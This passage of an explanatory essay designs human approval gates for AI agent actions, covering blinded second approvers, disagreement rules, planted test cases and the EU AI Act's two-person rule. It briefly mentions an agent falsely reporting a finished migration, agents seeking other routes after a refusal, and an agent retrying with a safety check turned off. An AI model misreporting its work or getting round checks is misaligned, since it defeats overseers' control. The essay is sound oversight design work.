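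Before the agent presents its plan, the approver writes down what the job should change and what must not happen. For the shop, the approver might write, "Change only the customer tables and the website's database setting. No records leave our servers. Keep the old database until the record counts match." If the approver saw the plan first, a convincing one could shape their idea of what the job requires.

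The closest experiment suggests that such limits may not help if they leave most decisions for later. A third group in Yan's study, 35 people, set standing rules for spending money, sending or publishing information, deleting things and reading private data. Each rule could be "allow", "ask" or "never". Participants chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so they still had to make most of the decisions later. They stopped 40% of the actions that went too far, compared with 60% among people who wrote no rules and decided on every action.

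The "never" rules blocked all 31 excessive actions they covered. Participants approved 133 of the 199 excessive actions that "ask" rules sent back to them. They may have felt already protected by having rules, but the study did not test this. Yan recruited some of this group separately after the random assignment, so the groups may have differed in other ways.

These were general rules about kinds of action, whereas the shop's limits concern one job. Even so, the result suggests having software enforce limits wherever possible. Software can compare the record counts and block deletion of the old database until they match, without asking anyone. Where a limit needs human judgement, the gate can show the limit in the approver's own words beside the agent's request.

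Writing limits first can't protect against a danger the approver never thought of. In the face-matching experiment by Kokje and colleagues, people who answered before seeing the AI's advice still made some of the same mistakes as the AI. The approver therefore also needs to see what the agent is about to change.

### Show the facts before the agent's argument

When the agent asks to delete the old database, the gate could show the approver this:

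| | |
|---|---|
| Target | Old customer database, 200,000 records |
| Change | Permanent deletion |
| Relevant history | The agent has copied 198,400 records to the new server |
| Can it be undone? | Only from last night's backup, without today's orders |
| Your limit | "Keep the old database until the record counts match" |

An approval prompt that showed only the delete command would leave out the 1,600 missing records. The agent might also mistakenly report that the migration had finished successfully. The prompt should therefore take its facts from the server's logs and hide the agent's explanation until the approver has recorded a first decision.

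*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* tested four displays on 80 volunteers. Each person judged 12 requests from an agent, half of which broke the user's instructions. The last column gives d′, calculated from the published counts.

| What people saw | Harmful requests stopped | Harmless requests approved | Median time | d′ |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Short description | 45% | 92% | 16 seconds | 1.3 |
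| Exact details of the action | 57% | 90% | 23 seconds | 1.4 |
| Details, the user's instructions and a full log | 68% | 88% | 39 seconds | 1.6 |
| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 76% | 86% | 33 seconds | 1.8 |

People refused more harmless requests as the displays became more detailed, so part of the improvement came from a stricter threshold. But d′ also rose, so the extra information helped them tell the two kinds of request apart. Most of the gain came from showing the facts at all. The difference between the last two displays could be due to chance, since only 20 people used each one.

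Stating the combined effect made no difference when the harm depended on a chain of several steps. People approved 7 of 30 such requests with each of the last two displays. Migrations often involve chains like this, and the approver probably needs to see the steps in order.

A clear summary can also anchor approvers in a new way. The volunteers saw only correct statements, but in practice software has to produce them. In a separate test, the monitoring software behind the display flagged 107 of 120 violations, missed seven and could not evaluate six. An approver who relied on the display would have little chance of noticing the seven. The gate should link each fact to its log entry and clearly mark missing information.

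Salerno and colleagues suggest showing the reviewer whether an action can be undone, but this is still only a proposal. The screening evidence on anchoring supports hiding the agent's argument at first, as does Anthropic's finding that its automated reviewer did better without the agent's explanations. But people may use explanations differently from a model, so hiding the argument also needs testing.

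An approval should cover only the action that the person saw. If the agent changes the command afterwards, it must get a new approval. A refusal should apply more broadly because, as Salerno and colleagues point out, agents are designed to look for another route after a refusal. If the approver refuses to let the agent delete the old database, the software should block every way of deleting it.

### Add a second approver who cannot see the first decision

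For the deletion, a second person judges the same facts separately. Their screen shows that the first approver has answered but hides the answer. Neither person should see the automated reviewer's verdict, which could sway them both.

The two approvers should also know different things, because the second is useful only for catching what the first misses. The developer who asked for the migration knows its purpose, while a database administrator may know that the accounts department still uses the old server.

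The Houston Forensic Science Center uses a similar check for firearms evidence. The second examiner can usually see the first examiner's notes and conclusions, but the laboratory hides them in some cases. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners reached different conclusions in eight of 40 such cases. The examiners resolved all eight by discussion, without the third examiner the laboratory provides for conflicts. The paper gives no figure for ordinary checks, so it doesn't show how many of these disagreements would still have occurred if the second examiner had seen the first one's notes.

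### What the second approver adds

How much a second approver helps depends heavily on how independently they judge. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose agents submit 10,000 plans, of which 100 are harmful. Each approver catches 60% of the harmful plans and wrongly stops 5% of the harmless ones.

A single reviewer stops 60 harmful plans and 495 harmless ones. If a second reviewer works independently and either can stop a plan, the second catches 60% of the 40 harmful plans the first missed, or 24 more. The second reviewer also stops 5% of the 9,405 harmless plans the first approved, which adds 470 false stops.

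An arbiter who settles disagreements can reduce the false stops. Both reviewers stop 36 of the harmful plans and about 25 of the harmless ones. They disagree about 48 harmful plans and about 940 harmless ones. If the arbiter upholds 80% of the correct stops and 20% of the false ones in these disagreements, that adds 38 harmful plans and 188 harmless ones to those both reviewers stopped.

| Who can stop a plan | Harmful plans stopped | Harmless plans stopped | False stops per harmful plan stopped |
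|---|---:|---:|---:|
| One reviewer, working alone | 60 | 495 | 8 |
| Either of two reviewers | 84 | 965 | 11 |
| Two reviewers, with an arbiter for disagreements | 74 | 213 | 3 |
| Two reviewers, only if both agree | 36 | 25 | 0.7 |

With an arbiter, two reviewers stop 14 more harmful plans than one reviewer would, and they make 282 fewer false stops. But every plan needs a second review, and the arbiter has to decide almost 1,000 cases.

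Now suppose the second reviewer is anchored by seeing the first one's approval and so catches only a quarter of the first reviewer's misses. If either can stop a plan, the pair catches 70 harmful plans instead of 84. The second reviewer adds 10 catches instead of 24, even though the procedure takes just as many reviews.

Even blinded reviewers are unlikely to reach 84, because some harmful plans are hard for anyone to recognise. Blinded Dutch second readers caught only a third of the cancers that their colleagues had missed. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* (Chen and Howe, 2016) cites a similar laboratory result, in which two searchers tended to miss the same rare targets.

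### Choose the disagreement rule by the cost of each error

In the example, letting either reviewer stop a plan catches about ten more harmful plans than using an arbiter but causes 752 more false stops, or about 78 for each extra catch. Either reviewer should therefore be able to stop a plan if missing a harmful one is worse than 78 false stops. Using an arbiter catches 38 more harmful plans than requiring both reviewers to agree but causes 188 more false stops, or about five for each extra catch. Requiring agreement therefore makes sense only if a miss is less harmful than about five false stops. Between these limits, the arbiter is the best choice, leaving aside the arbiter's own time.

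If a false stop costs the shop $200 in delay, the upper limit is about $16,000. Losing customer records would probably cost far more, so either approver should be able to stop the deletion. A change to the website's settings that somebody can reverse in a minute may not need an approver at all.

The limits depend on how common harmful plans are. If 10 of the 10,000 plans are harmful rather than 100, the upper limit rises from 78 false stops to about 790. An automated reviewer that removes most harmful plans before people see them therefore strengthens the case for an arbiter, unless the remaining harm is very severe.

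A shop can also make false stops less disruptive. Like a recall in screening, a stop could lead to a test, such as comparing the two databases record by record or restoring the backup on a spare machine. If the test takes ten minutes and settles the question, the shop can tolerate many more false stops. In the Dutch arbitration results, the third reader dismissed some cancers along with the false alarms. This supports using a test for the actions where a mistake would do the most damage, because a test could produce evidence that neither reviewer had seen.

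### Measure the gate with planted cases

The shop won't know whether its approvers catch 60% of harmful plans or 15%, because it only hears about misses that cause visible damage. It can find out by planting harmful plans among the real ones, as Anthropic did with one dangerous command per tester.

The number of planted cases needed for a given margin of error is

n = 1.96² × p × (1 − p) / margin²

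Here p is the catch rate, and 1.96 is the value for 95% confidence. The required number of planted cases is largest when p is 50%. At that rate, a margin of error of ten percentage points requires 3.84 × 0.25 / 0.01, or about 96 planted cases. A margin of five points requires four times as many.

If 96 planted plans were mixed in with 10,000 real ones, they would make up about 1% of what approvers see. At that rate, someone who reviews 50 plans a week would see about one planted plan every two weeks and would need almost four years to see 96. The shop should therefore measure the whole team rather than rank individuals. It would need about 350 planted plans in each of two periods to have a good chance of noticing a fall in the catch rate from 70% to 60%.

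Measuring what the second approver adds takes more planted plans, because only the ones the first approver missed count. If the first approver catches 60%, 96 planted plans leave about 38 misses, and the shop can measure the share of those that the second approver catches only to within about 15 points. The shop would need about 240 planted plans to get 96 misses.

The formula also assumes that the cases are independent. Planting the same dangerous command 96 times would mostly measure how recognisable that command is. Real mistakes are a better source of variety. In one incident that Anthropic describes, a safety check failed and the agent tried again with the check turned off. The shop could adapt this into a plan that skips the record count after the first count fails to match.

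### What other inspectors have learned from planting cases

Planted cases have to look real. At many airports, software adds stored images of weapons to the X-rays of real bags. In *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022), 51 security officers at a European airport rated 600 of these images. Officers there normally caught 88% of the planted threats, but the raters judged that 34% of the images had a visible flaw or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 65% for threats placed among loose items in a tray and 8% for threats placed in a bag. If officers learn to recognise the flaws, their catch rate will overstate how many real weapons they would find.

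Houston's laboratory had the same problem with invented criminal cases. Between 2015 and 2018, Hundl and colleagues submitted 973, and analysts completed 901, all satisfactorily. The analysts recognised 51 as tests, sometimes because the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer or the fingerprints were too good. The shop would need to plant more than a false command in the prompt, because an approver who checks the server before deciding should find files and logs that match the planted plan. The software must also make sure that the plan can never run.

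Inspectors often do better when they know they are being tested. Radiologists in a study by Evans and colleagues missed far more of the planted cancers during routine work than in an announced session. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories also made more errors on disguised samples than on declared tests. An annual exam for approvers would therefore probably overestimate how many errors they catch in routine work.

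The laboratory's tests also found faults outside the analysts' work. One form had a ticked box asking for fingerprints, which both the supervisor and the analyst missed. Planted plans could similarly reveal that a refusal does not stop the agent, or that the second approver's screen shows the first approver's answer.

A team must also decide how to count uncertain answers. *Blind testing in firearms* (Neuman, Hundl and colleagues, 2022) reports that examiners never wrongly matched or excluded a bullet or cartridge case in 51 planted cases. But they answered "inconclusive" in 225 of the 529 comparisons that had a definite answer, including 106 of the 143 where the items came from different guns. At an approval gate, a request for more information should count as a catch if it keeps the harmful action from running. But the team should record these requests separately, because an approver who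 questions everything would catch every planted case.

Planting more known targets does not reliably sharpen people's attention. Chen and Howe had volunteers search images for rare targets, then raised the share of images with a target from 4% to 44% by adding known ones. The searchers found more of the real targets but also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that these searchers were better at telling images with a target from those without one than a pair of searchers whose disagreements went to a reviewer. With only 13 or 14 searchers in each experiment, the study could have missed a modest benefit.

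### Cost, delay and trust

The most obvious objection to a second approver is the time it takes. If each review in the worked example takes five minutes, the second reviewer spends 833 hours on 10,000 plans. That is about 35 hours for each extra harmful plan caught, or 83 hours if the reviewer is anchored.

The second reviewer spends far less time per harmful plan caught if they see only plans with irreversible actions. Suppose 500 of the 10,000 plans are irreversible and include half of the harmful ones. Reviewing these a second time takes 42 hours and catches 12 more harmful plans, at 3.5 hours each, with about 21 extra false stops. The Swedish trial applied the same principle when it kept second readers for the highest-risk mammograms. This approach depends on sorting the plans correctly, because a harmful plan that the software classifies as reversible gets only one reviewer.

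A second approval also causes delay, especially if the administrator is asleep when the agent finishes at midnight. The agent can continue with work that is easy to undo while the deletion waits. If nobody answers, the software should keep the old database. Better still, the shop could archive the old database for a month instead of deleting it, which would give people time to notice missing records and might make the second approval unnecessary.

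Planted cases may make approvers feel that their employer is trying to trick them. How they react probably depends on the consequences of a poor score. Under European Union rules, airport officers whose catch rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to screening. That may be reasonable for a full-time inspector, but it gives people a strong reason to look for signs that a case is fake instead of looking for danger.

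Houston's laboratory made spotting the test cases part of the analysts' job. Analysts who correctly identified a test received a coffee-shop gift card, and those who mistook a real case for a test paid a dollar. Analysts had to explain why they suspected a case, which helped the laboratory make later tests more realistic. Hundl and colleagues consider the support of staff and managers essential, but they did not measure whether the programme changed people's trust.

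The shop could tell approvers that it plants cases, without saying when, and reveal each one soon after the decision so that they don't blame the agent for a dangerous plan it never proposed. Anybody who suspects a test should still stop the plan and report the suspicion, since the plan might be real. The laboratory's planted cases made up about 5% of the workload, and Hundl and colleagues estimate that a similar programme needs at least two full-time staff. A small company might manage only a few planted plans a month, which would be enough to reveal a gate that catches almost nothing but too few to measure a small improvement.

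### Europe's two-person rule

Article 14(5) of the EU AI Act will require at least two people to check each match from a remote biometric identification system, such as software that compares faces on a camera feed with a list of wanted people. These people must be competent, trained and authorised, and they must separately verify and confirm the match before the organisation using the system acts on it. The rule does not cover agent actions such as migrating a database.

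The requirement applies from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), an overview updated in October 2026. An amending law postponed the rules for high-risk systems, partly because the technical standards were late. That law took effect on 27 July 2026 (FPF, *EU AI Act Timeline*, 2026). The two-person check does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where it is disproportionate under European or national law, so some of the most consequential uses may be exempt.

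Because both people must confirm the match, either can prevent action on it. This is the strictest of the disagreement rules in the worked example, and it suits a decision that could lead to the wrong person being detained. But the article requires only that the two verify the match "separately". It does not specify whether the second person may know the first one's answer. The word "independent" is ambiguous in the same way in screening studies. The Act's introductory text, quoted by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, also allows the system's operator to be one of the two.

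Article 14 also requires providers to help the people overseeing a high-risk system stay aware of automation bias. Awareness may not be enough, since in an experiment by Rezazade Mehrizi and colleagues, a video about AI's pitfalls made no significant difference to radiologists' errors. An organisation could hide the first person's answer from the second and plant false matches to see how many each person rejects, though Article 14 requires neither measure.
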